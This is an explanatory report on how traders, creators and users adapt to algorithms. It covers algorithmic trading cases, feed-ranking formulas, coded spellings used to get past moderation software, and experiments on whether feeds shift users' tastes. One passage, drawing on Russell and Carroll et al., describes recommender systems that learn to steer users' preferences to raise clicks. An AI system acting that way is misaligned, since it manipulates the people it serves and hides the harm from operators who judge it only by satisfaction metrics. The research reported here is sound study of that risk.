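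Many dark pools take their prices from a public exchange. If the public price rises before the pool updates its own, a fast trader can buy there at the old price. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a finding that high-frequency traders are on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of trades at such out-of-date prices. But the profits may be modest. An earlier study that Aquilina and colleagues cite put the potential profit in British dark pools at about £4.2 million a year, far below their own estimate of about £60 million for races in British shares.

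### The Timber Hill case

Two Norwegian day traders, working from home, exploited a trading algorithm without special software. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They did not know each other, but each worked out how a market-making program at the brokerage Timber Hill changed its prices. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age.

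The program traded in shares that few other people were buying or selling. Whenever someone bought from it, it raised its prices, however small the purchase. Norway's Supreme Court described how the men used this (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). To illustrate with invented numbers, a trader might buy 5,000 shares from the program at 100 kroner, then buy 50 at a time, pushing its prices up with each purchase. Once the program was offering to buy at 103, he would sell everything back to it, at prices that dropped as he sold. The sequence usually took a few minutes, and it also worked in reverse.

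Between November 2007 and March 2008, one man did this 42 times and the other 30. They made about 243,000 and 156,000 kroner before fees, though they sometimes lost money. Their trades set off alarms at the Oslo exchange, which at one point suspended trading in one of the shares.

In October 2010 Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the law against manipulation, but they disagreed about whether the law was meant to punish this kind of conduct.

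The majority, which admitted some doubt, noted that the men had traded openly and on a small scale, and that experts considered their method acceptable. Their trading had also led Timber Hill to fix a faulty program. The majority reasoned that a firm that automates to save money may accept, as a business cost, that others will exploit its program's predictable responses. The judges were reluctant to use criminal law to limit how other investors adapt to a pre-programmed pattern.

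The dissenting judges replied that a human trader would have noticed the losses and stopped. The program could not, so the men could keep creating false prices for months. They could have reported the fault to the regulator, and their only purpose was to profit from it. The dissent's point about outsiders has some support, because price swings in one of the shares had affected a Norwegian bank's own products, and a manager at the bank had contacted the exchange several times.

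The case is unusual because two people with home computers could learn a program's rule by trial and error. They could do this only because the program was crude and the market was quiet. In a heavily traded share, other traders would have disturbed the pattern before the two could work it out.

### Experiments with people and algorithms

Researchers cannot observe how today's investors would trade without algorithms, and they do not know the true value of a share. Small laboratory markets avoid both problems. In a common design from 1988, participants trade an asset that pays a random dividend in each of 15 rounds and is worthless afterwards. If the average dividend is 24, the asset is worth 360 at the start and 24 less after each round. Participants can work this out, yet prices usually rise well above the asset's value and then crash.

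Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested whether people trade differently when they merely think an algorithm might be present. They told some groups of six that everyone in the market was human, and others that one trader might be a program. They then compared the two kinds of groups, using only those that were in fact all human. Bubbles were clearly smaller where people thought they might be trading with a program. One possible reason is that people expected a program to be more rational than a human, and so were less willing to bet on someone overpaying later.

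All participants had first seen a picture of the words that earlier participants used to describe a trading algorithm. This kept their expectations similar, but Farjam and Kirchkamp acknowledge that it may also have hinted at how to behave.

However, *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leal and Hanaki (2018) and Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found that announcing a possible algorithm did not improve prices. The experiments may conflict because they involved different kinds of algorithm. Leal and Hanaki studied programs that manipulate prices, and Angerer and colleagues studied programs that exploit price differences between markets. People who expect a manipulative program have less reason to trust prices than people who expect one that calculates carefully. No one has yet tested this explanation by changing only the kind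 of program people expect.

Asparouhova and colleagues let students trade by hand, run simple algorithms themselves, or do both. The researchers expected that choosing an algorithm would make people think ahead and keep prices closer to the asset's value. Students used the algorithms in two-thirds to four-fifths of all trades, but bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets where everyone traded by hand. In the early rounds, spreads were wider and there were more sudden crashes and surges. Students who used only algorithms earned no more than others, while those who also traded by hand did better.

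Only four sessions were purely manual, all in 2017, while most of the sessions with programs took place in 2022 and 2023. Differences between the student groups could therefore have affected the comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that giving everyone a trading program will make the market calmer.

*Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) reports an experiment that measured who gains when a program replaces one human trader. Participants valued the asset differently, so trade could benefit both sides, and news arrived partway through. When the program posted offers, as a market maker does, the market achieved 60 per cent of the possible gains, up from 35 per cent, but the program captured almost all of the increase. When the program only accepted other people's offers, it took out-of-date ones after the news, much as the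 fast firms do in London. This did not significantly change the total gains, but it left the average human with less.

Both programs made prices more accurate and less volatile, the usual signs of a healthier market. Prices alone therefore didn't show that the average human was no better off, or was worse off. However, participants who scored low on a reasoning test earned more in markets with a program, while those who scored high earned less.

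### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A report by US regulators that autumn traced the fall to a large investment fund's sale of share-index futures. The fund used an algorithm that sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price.

Such a program can speed itself up. Suppose it sells 10 contracts for every 100 that traded in the previous minute. Fast firms buy them, but they don't want to hold many, so they sell them on to one another. If each contract changes hands three times, volume rises even though no lasting buyer has appeared. The program responds to the higher volume by selling faster. Meanwhile, market makers who see prices moving strangely may switch off their own programs to avoid losses. This is prudent for each of them, but when many do it together, hardly anyone is left to buy.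 The fund wanted to sell without attracting attention and the fast firms wanted to avoid risk, but their actions could lead to a crash that neither intended.

People still dispute the cause. The company that ran the futures exchange objected that the fund's order was only a small part of the day's trading. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, attributes the crash to high-frequency trading and cites the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues. But Kirilenko's group said the initial pressure came from a large automated selling program. High-frequency trading could have made the fall much worse without starting it.

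The crashes in Asparouhova and colleagues' laboratory market offer some support for the view that no single participant caused the 2010 flash crash. They were most common in early rounds, when participants had not yet learned how one another's programs would behave. A student market with simple programs can show that crashes can happen this way, but not that the 2010 crash did.

In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but the plea did not settle how much his orders had contributed to the crash. His orders could move prices only if other traders or their programs took them as a sign of what people wanted to buy and sell.

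## How did creators and publishers adapt to recommender systems?

A single company controls the ranking that brings a video maker her audience, whereas nobody runs the market that a trader faces. Creators (people who make posts, videos or music for an online audience) and publishers therefore work hard to find out what ranks well. They have changed how long their videos run and how they spell words, and some political parties have changed how often they attack their opponents.

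### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, the software predicts how likely that person is to do various things with each available post, such as liking it, commenting on it or asking to see less of its kind. The operator gives every action a weight. The software multiplies each probability p by its weight w, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

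Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

Suppose that out of 1,000 people who see a recipe, 100 would like it and 2 would write a long comment. Out of 1,000 who see a post mocking vegetarians, 20 would like it and 10 would write a long comment. If a like and a comment each count for one point, the recipe scores 102 and the mocking post scores 30. If a comment counts for 30 points instead, the recipe scores 160 and the mocking post scores 320. The audience's tastes haven't changed, but a creator who wants to reach people now has a reason to write posts like the mocking one.

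### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that contact with friends and family was better for people than passive viewing. The company was also responding to a decline in comments and original posts. According to internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Facebook measured success with a system that gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment.

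That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that the staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties reported something similar. According to an internal report by two Facebook researchers in April 2019, one Polish party's social media team said the ranking change had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative, by its estimate. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Polish parties also spoke of a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks but ended up using what worked.

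These documents are good evidence of what publishers and parties told Facebook, but weaker evidence of what the ranking did. The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and it was convenient for the party to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed also had a grievance, having lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. In Spain, the share of insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but this followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which may explain some of the increase.

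Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades. That is true, but the researchers had made a narrower claim, that parties and publishers changed their posts to suit the ranking. A long-running trend in partisanship doesn't explain why a party's own staff dated the shift to 2018.

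By Facebook's main measures the change had worked, slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. But many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse, and there were complaints like Peretti's. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests found that removing the boost reduced false content. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the fix if it would substantially reduce interaction. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

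Other publishers adapted by depending on Facebook less. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the 2018 change, after years of shifting policies, had convinced them that they couldn't rely on Facebook for traffic. Some realised this late, including Topix, a news site known for its local forums. It lost 53 per cent of its traffic in six months, and another company bought it the following year.

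### Longer videos and shorter songs

YouTube gives creators part of the revenue from ads in their videos. It used to allow one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. Many creators didn't know this until November 2015, when a new editing tool made the option obvious. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used the tool's launch to study what creators do when they can show more ads. Her data covered about 1.3 million videos from 2013 to January 2017, made by 15,877 German channels that had mostly made videos under ten minutes.

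Kerkhof compared channels that began making more videos of 10 to 14 minutes with channels that did not. That comparison alone could mislead, because creators who care most about money might both lengthen their videos and choose different subjects. She therefore used the typical length of a channel's videos before the launch. A channel with nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes more easily than one with three-minute videos, and neither had chosen its length with the rule in mind.

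Creators who gained the option to show more ads became 20 percentage points less likely to make a mainstream video, a fall of about half. A video counted as mainstream if it had a keyword in the top 1 per cent by views for its category that month. Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers who dislike ads can easily find another channel on a popular subject, but have fewer alternatives in a niche. Videos with more ad breaks got more views and proportionally fewer likes.

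Sun and Zhu (2013) found that advertising pushed bloggers on a Chinese platform towards the mainstream, as many people had expected. The ads there were unobtrusive, so bloggers did not risk driving readers away. Kerkhof's measure relies on keywords that creators choose themselves, and they may have changed these labels more than their videos. The ten-minute rule also governed pay rather than ranking, but it was a real rule with a known date, which is rare in research on creators.

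The evidence on songs is less clear. In *Drawing listener attention in popular music*, Léveillé Gauvin (2017) analysed 303 American top-10 singles from 1986 to 2015. The average instrumental introduction shrank from about 22 seconds in the mid-1980s to 5 seconds in 2015, according to The Lantern. A listener who can easily skip a song may not wait 22 seconds for the singing, so musicians have a reason to start sooner.

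Streaming can explain only part of this, since Spotify did not open in the United States until 2011. Léveillé Gauvin considers streaming a contributor, and points out in *Has music streaming killed the instrumental intro?* (2017) that compact discs had already made skipping much easier than on vinyl or cassette. He also compared the same artists' most-streamed and least-streamed songs on Spotify. If attention-grabbing features helped a song, the popular ones should have had more of them, but Trebuchet reports that he found no evidence of this. Musicians may all have adopted shorter introductions by then, leaving little difference to detect, or fashion may have changed for other reasons.

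### How creators learn hidden rules

Anyone could see the ten-minute rule, but how platforms rank content is usually secret, so creators have to infer it from results. From September 2017 to January 2018, Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, followed discussions among Instagram influencers, who earn money from their large followings. The influencers read marketers' blogs, swapped tips in closed Facebook groups and ran what they called A/B tests, trying two strategies and comparing the results. Cotter, in *Platform Epistemology*, adds that influencers also learn from contacts who work for the platforms.

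A home-made test like this is weak evidence because two posts on one account usually differ in several ways, and Instagram may change its ranking between them. Influencers knew this, and one asked whether anyone in the group worked for Instagram or whether the advice was "all just a myth".

The creators agreed that Instagram's ranking rewarded likes and comments, but disagreed about how to respond. Some believed that Instagram could detect real relationships, so they answered every comment and worked on original posts. Others thought relationships were easy to fake. They followed strangers and later unfollowed those who had not followed back, or they formed "pods", private groups whose members liked and commented on one another's new posts. Pods often set a minimum number of words per comment so that the comments looked genuine. The creators also argued over whether Instagram secretly hid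 some accounts, a practice known as shadowbanning, or those accounts were just doing badly. People who weren't sure varied their hashtags to be safe.

Published rankings let us check some of these beliefs. Twitter released part of its code in 2023, and its documentation valued a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet, according to a summary by the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. Twitter, by then renamed X, left the weights out of a new release in January 2026, according to VentureBeat. X published the working values on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. Within about two weeks, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) was advising musicians on how to use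 video, replies and links.

So creators who believed that replies matter more than likes were right about X and, in 2018, about Facebook. Other advice misread the formula. On the day of the August release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, warned that one report could destroy a post. A report did carry a weight of −234, against 0.5 for a like, but X multiplies each weight by the predicted chance of the action. If that chance is one in 10,000, the post loses about 0.023 points, and a 5 per cent chance of a like more than makes up for it. (An actual report may still hurt a post by raising the prediction for later viewers.)

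Even accurate knowledge of a recommender system goes out of date. Mick recorded in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response rose in four steps between August and December 2026, from 43.2 points to 55.72. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

### Coded spellings

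Platforms also use software to find posts that break their rules, and creators try to guess which words it will flag. On TikTok they write "seggs" for sex, "unalive" for kill and "le$bean" for lesbian, a practice known as algospeak. In interviews in 2022, creators described learning by trial and error after TikTok removed videos they considered harmless. A sex educator whispered certain words, suspecting the software analyzed speech as well as captions. Others wrote "fake body" on videos of people in revealing clothes, hoping the software would not classify them as nudity.

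Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, concluded that disguised spellings help creators avoid penalties but often hinder good content. How much they help is uncertain. One creator lost a video containing the word "harassment" and found that versions with the word disguised stayed up, but this is a single case, and the interviewers had sought out people who already used such spellings. A TikTok spokeswoman has called users' fears misplaced, pointing to popular videos on sex-related subjects. Those videos show that TikTok does not ban the subjects outright, but its software could still remove some harmless videos by mistake.

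News organisations have taken up the practice too. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team replaces letters with numbers and symbols such as asterisks. It avoids invented words because people outside a particular group may not understand them, and because the broadcaster works in 32 languages.

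### When creators converge and when they specialise

If creators all compete for the same ranking, their work might become alike. Two models from 2022 treat the choice of what to make as a game. In both, each viewer's tastes and each item's qualities are lists of numbers, and the feed scores an item by how well the two lists match. The game is in equilibrium when no creator can gain by making something else.

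In Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, creators compete for a fixed amount of attention. The chance that viewer c sees creator i's item is

pᵢ(c) = exp(mᵢ/τ) / [exp(m₁/τ) + … + exp(mₙ/τ)]

where m is the match between viewer and item, and n is the number of creators. When τ is small, the best match gets nearly all the attention. When τ is large, the feed spreads attention around, for example because it is exploring, which means showing people items it is less sure about in order to learn their tastes.

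Suppose half the viewers want only comedy and half want only cookery. Three creators make cookery-comedy, which scores 0.71 as a match for every viewer, and a fourth is choosing what to make. If she made cookery-comedy too, she would get a quarter of the attention. Pure comedy would score 1 for half the viewers and 0 for the rest. It would get her about 43 per cent of the attention if τ were 0.1 but only about 22 per cent if τ were 1, so at the higher value she would do better by making cookery-comedy.

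Hron and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough exploration, creators have almost nothing to gain by departing from the average taste, while little exploration encourages them to find and defend niches. Exploration gives unusual work a chance, but it also shows that work to many people who don't want it, so niche creators lose the advantage of reliably reaching those who do.

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, assume that each viewer always sees the best match, and ask what it costs to be good at several things. An item of overall quality q costs q^β to make. In the earlier example of comedy and cookery audiences, an item that scores 1 with one audience and 0 with the other costs 1, so serving both with separate items costs 2. A single item that scores 1 with both must have a quality of √2, so it costs 2^(β/2), which is about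 1.4 when β is 1, exactly 2 when β is 2, and 4 when β is 4.

The threshold in their theorem for this case is also 2. Creators all work in one genre up to that value and specialise above it. More generally, specialisation depends on how much tastes differ and how costly versatility is, not on the number of creators. Creators in a single genre compete away all their profit, but specialists can keep some.

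Both papers use real ratings only to describe the audience. Hron and colleagues took the tastes of 943 users of the film site MovieLens and 13,698 listeners on the music site LastFM, then had simulated creators adjust their items step by step. The creators clustered as τ rose, as the theory predicts. Real creators can't see these lists of numbers, and they differ in skill. An operator also can't easily test a ranking on creators before launching it, because creators take time to adapt and giving two groups of them different rankings would limit which viewers each group reaches.

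The creators Kerkhof studied moved into niches, as the prediction of specialisation suggests, but they seem to have done so because of advertising, which neither model includes. As their subjects became more varied, their video lengths clustered just above ten minutes. On Facebook, too, publishers covering different subjects found that provoking arguments was rewarded. Creators can therefore be alike in format or tone while making different things, and a model can miss this if it lets them choose only how to match viewers' tastes.

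An operator can also use exposure to reward creators. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, find that the most profitable ranking for an advertising-funded platform shows people some posts they would be better off not seeing, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more. X does something similar. According to Mick, it may test a new post from an account with under 50,000 followers by showing it to strangers, at around the sixteenth place in their feeds.

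### AI-written posts and replies

AI tools have made posts much cheaper to produce. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, a tool that cut every cost by the same proportion would raise quality without changing the number of genres. A tool that let one creator please very different audiences at little extra cost would push creators towards a single genre. The model predates the spread of AI tools. It also assumes that improving an item always makes it more costly to produce, so it is of little use for understanding people who post large amounts of poor material.

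X has responded to that material by automatically labeling some replies "llm slop" ("llm" stands for large language model). The label lasts 30 days, as do those for gibberish and for replying too fast. In late 2026 X began exempting some replies that belong to a real conversation. By December a person could answer someone who had replied to her without risking a label, although a week earlier X's own test had treated such exchanges differently. Accounts with large followings were already exempt.

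X is also acting against creators who exploit its weights. A reply between two accounts that follow each other is worth 20 points, so creators have a reason to end every post with a question. X's AI model, Grok, now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and X's code contains a penalty that would give such posts no points for predicted replies. Mick, who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude, thinks the penalty is probably in force, but the final switch for it is missing from the public code.

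The same release contains a measure that recalls Facebook's trouble with reshares. A stranger's post would lose 70 per cent of its score if its reposts exceeded 7 per cent of its likes, or if people clicked its link at an unusually high rate. The code's name for this pattern is "negativity", and the measure was not active in December.

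## Do recommender systems change what their users want?

Creators change their work to suit a ranking, and operators judge the ranking by how users respond. Operators may take more clicks and longer visits as evidence that users are getting more of what they want, but this evidence is much weaker if the feed has changed what users want. A feed could get more clicks by learning people's tastes or by shifting those tastes towards whatever it can easily supply, and the record of clicks might look the same in both cases.

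### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high vine, cannot reach them, and says they are too green. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to criticize the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. His chapter *Sour grapes* (2016, from a book first published in 1983) points out that a utilitarian would see no loss in barring the fox from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him.

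Elster calls wants that have changed in this way adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he meant a change that people do not notice in themselves and that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. According to the preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, if people's wants adapted endlessly, any arrangement would satisfy them, and counting satisfied wants would not help anyone choose between arrangements.

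*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) objects that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the test is how the person herself judges them. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching may know exactly how that happened and still think teaching worth loving. A listener who loves jazz because Spotify kept playing it has no obvious reason to regret it. The objection succeeds against anyone who would condemn a want for its origin alone, but it is weaker if the system has also changed the standards by which people judge their wants.

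The fox changed his mind because he lacked an option. A feed seldom puts anything completely out of reach, and is more likely to change people by showing them some things repeatedly. But people can also change what they click or post while still wanting the same things.

### Users who train their feed

Users may respond to an item partly to influence what the software will show them later, which Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call strategization. One participant in their study, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song despite disliking it, hoping to hear more punk.

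The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the software would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song, and told the rest nothing new. In fact the player picked songs at random for everyone. People in the "likes" group rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 in the "time" group.

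The participants may have just been doing what the instructions hinted at. But people in the "time" group also rated about three fewer songs than those who had been told nothing new, even though their instructions did not mention ratings. The researchers had promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end. That half rated 3.6 more songs than the others and made three more skips within a song's first five seconds, presumably to teach the software faster.

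In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent described doing something similar on their own apps. This figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers and its results varied a lot over ten attempts. Some people left a playlist running for a day or two to get similar music recommended. Others used private browsing or spare accounts to keep a passing interest from affecting their recommendations. One YouTube user clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, to stay unpredictable.

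These people have wants of their own and are trying to get the software to satisfy them. Their efforts also make the operator's data harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that a new ranking might draw more likes because people are trying to correct it. The experiment's two main limits are that it told people how the software worked, which real services seldom do, and that it did not test whether this effort gets users better results.

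### Learning from likes

People also learn from likes what to post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. A doubling of likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets predicted 2 to 3 per cent more outrage from that user the next day. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers rewarded.

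Tweets alone can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers ran two experiments on an imitation of Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Their task was to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more often as the rounds went on.

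The tweets participants had scrolled through also influenced their first choice. When three-quarters of those tweets expressed outrage, the odds that a participant first chose a tweet expressing outrage were about five to one. When all of them were neutral, most participants first chose a neutral tweet. A feed can influence both kinds of learning, because it affects how many people see a post and can like it, and it selects the posts from which users learn what is normal.

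Brady and colleagues stress that they measured the expression of outrage, not the emotion. Participants in the experiments could have learned to pick the angry tweet without feeling angry, much as Winner's pupil drills for a test.

### Why a system might change its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software rewarded for clicks can learn to change its users so that they become more predictable. He suggested that people with extreme political views may be easier to predict, in which case the software could learn to push users toward such views. This would be steering, as in the example of the bank and its borrowers.

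The period over which a recommender system maximises clicks affects whether it changes users' tastes. Suppose a viewer clicks on 10 recommendations a week when they are varied. If the feed shows only angry political videos, she clicks on 5 in the first week, but she acquires a taste for them and then clicks on 20 a week. A system that maximises clicks over one week will keep the varied feed, because 10 is more than 5. A system that maximises clicks over four weeks will switch to the political videos, even if no engineer intended to change her taste, because they yield 65 clicks (5 + 20 + 20 + 20) and the varied feed yields only 40.

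In a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022), one system's recommendations scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes that simulated users had by the time they saw them, but −0.08 when judged by the tastes those users had started with. Since tastes drift anyway, the researchers also judged the recommendations by the tastes that users would have developed under random recommendations, and the score was −1.09.

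A version trained with a penalty for shifting tastes scored 5.28 by users' current tastes, 6.21 by their original ones and 4.57 by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. An operator that looked only at current satisfaction would choose the version without the penalty and never see what was wrong with it. This shows how the incentive could work, but measuring how far real tastes move would require experiments on people.

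### Experiments on Facebook and X

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, which could not block publication. From late September to late December, they reduced how much some of the 23,377 participants saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. These sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the comparison group.

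The treated users saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not detectably change on any of eight measures, including affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). The experiment could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In a companion study, replacing the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones also had no detectable effect on political attitudes, although people used the services less.

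Both experiments removed something from services that participants had often used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the opposite change. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. They analysed 4,965 people, roughly a quarter of whom had used the chronological feed beforehand.

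Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, 25.2 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off did not have the opposite effect, and neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

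The difference seems to depend partly on whom people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users who switched to it began following such accounts, which would remain in their feeds even if they switched back. Gauthier and colleagues calculate that the chronological feeds of people who had tried the ranking contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. These lasting follows could explain why switching off the ranking on Facebook did so little. They would also fit an earlier finding that people who left Facebook for a time in 2018 became less polarized, since those people also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed.

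The evidence for the effect of switching the algorithmic feed on comes from about 1,200 people who had all earlier rejected it as X's default. They may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger desire for control. The shift also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The results on X and Facebook conflict less than they seem to, because the Facebook experiment could exclude only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or larger.

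Affective polarization can change when researchers target it directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days they moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Seeing the posts also made people angrier and sadder straight away. The experiment doesn't show whether the change outlasts the feed that caused it, or how much hostility X's own ranking adds.

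### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Russell's suggestion about extreme views resembles a popular claim that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step towards radical videos. This claim is hard to test because people who watch such videos may have been looking for them.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2023) separated the two causes with automated accounts. Several bots first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then continued with what the person had actually watched, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always taking the top recommendation. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, said on X that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm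 Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

Users' own choices therefore seem to matter more than recommendations in leading them to radical videos. But bots have no tastes, so the study can't test whether recommendations change what users want. The real viewing histories may also reflect years of earlier recommendations, so a taste that the study counts as the user's own could have come partly from YouTube.

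In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead ran four experiments on people, recruiting 8,883 Americans to use a copy of YouTube with videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then picked more from sets of four recommendations. Either two or three of the four, depending on the participant's group, took the same side as the video they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

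The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. But choosing at random would have shifted viewing by about 12 points, because the slanted sets contained more videos from one side. So the change in viewing isn't evidence that people's tastes changed.

Opinions hardly moved. The slanted recommendations produced clear shifts in only two groups, both in the same experiment, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and some found that the opening video influenced moderates. In the fourth, a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos changed opinions no more than a sequence that stayed equally extreme. Liu and colleagues caution that they could not detect the effects of months or years of viewing, or effects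 on a small group of susceptible people.

### What short experiments can miss

Suppose that feeds moved some attitude by 0.01 standard deviations a month. The change would be 0.03 after three months, far too small for the Facebook experiment to detect, but 1.2 after ten years, which is very large. Nobody has shown that effects add up this way, and they may well fade, but an experiment lasting a few weeks can't show which happens.

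These experiments randomly change the feeds of a few thousand people, so they also miss any effect that reaches people through politicians, newspapers or friends. If feeds made public life angrier for everyone, both groups would be angrier and the comparison would show no effect. Voters who had never opened Facebook could still hear the Polish party that turned negative to suit it in 2018.

The evidence that feedback changes how people express themselves is strong, since the experiments and the Twitter records agree. Feeds also clearly affect what people choose, at least by changing what they see, and on X some of those choices lasted because people had followed new accounts. There is much less evidence about whether feeds change people's underlying wants. The field experiments mostly measured political opinions, and someone who changes her mind about Ukraine after reading different posts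 may have been persuaded, for good or bad reasons, without any change in what she values.

In the X experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed engaged more with X but reported no significant change in wellbeing, which is a reason not to treat heavier use as proof that a feed serves people. To find out whether the feed had changed what they wanted, researchers would have to follow people's tastes for years and then ask whether they endorsed the changes once they knew what had caused them. Some of the people Cen and colleagues surveyed were already wary that recommendations based on their past clicks would hold them to old tastes. One said, "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow".

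## How did warehouse workers adapt to automated warehouses?

A worker in an automated warehouse may get a new instruction every few seconds, which leaves her much less room to adapt than a video maker has. She can work faster, skip a safety step, or use whatever discretion the instructions allow. Most of the evidence comes from Amazon, where researchers and politicians have examined injuries and the pace of work, and from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where researchers ran field experiments on packers and pickers.

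### One item's path

Suppose a phone charger arrives at one of Amazon's robotic warehouses.

1. A worker called a stower scans the charger and puts it in a pocket of a tall shelf unit. Software records its place, and steers stowers towards pockets at a comfortable height.
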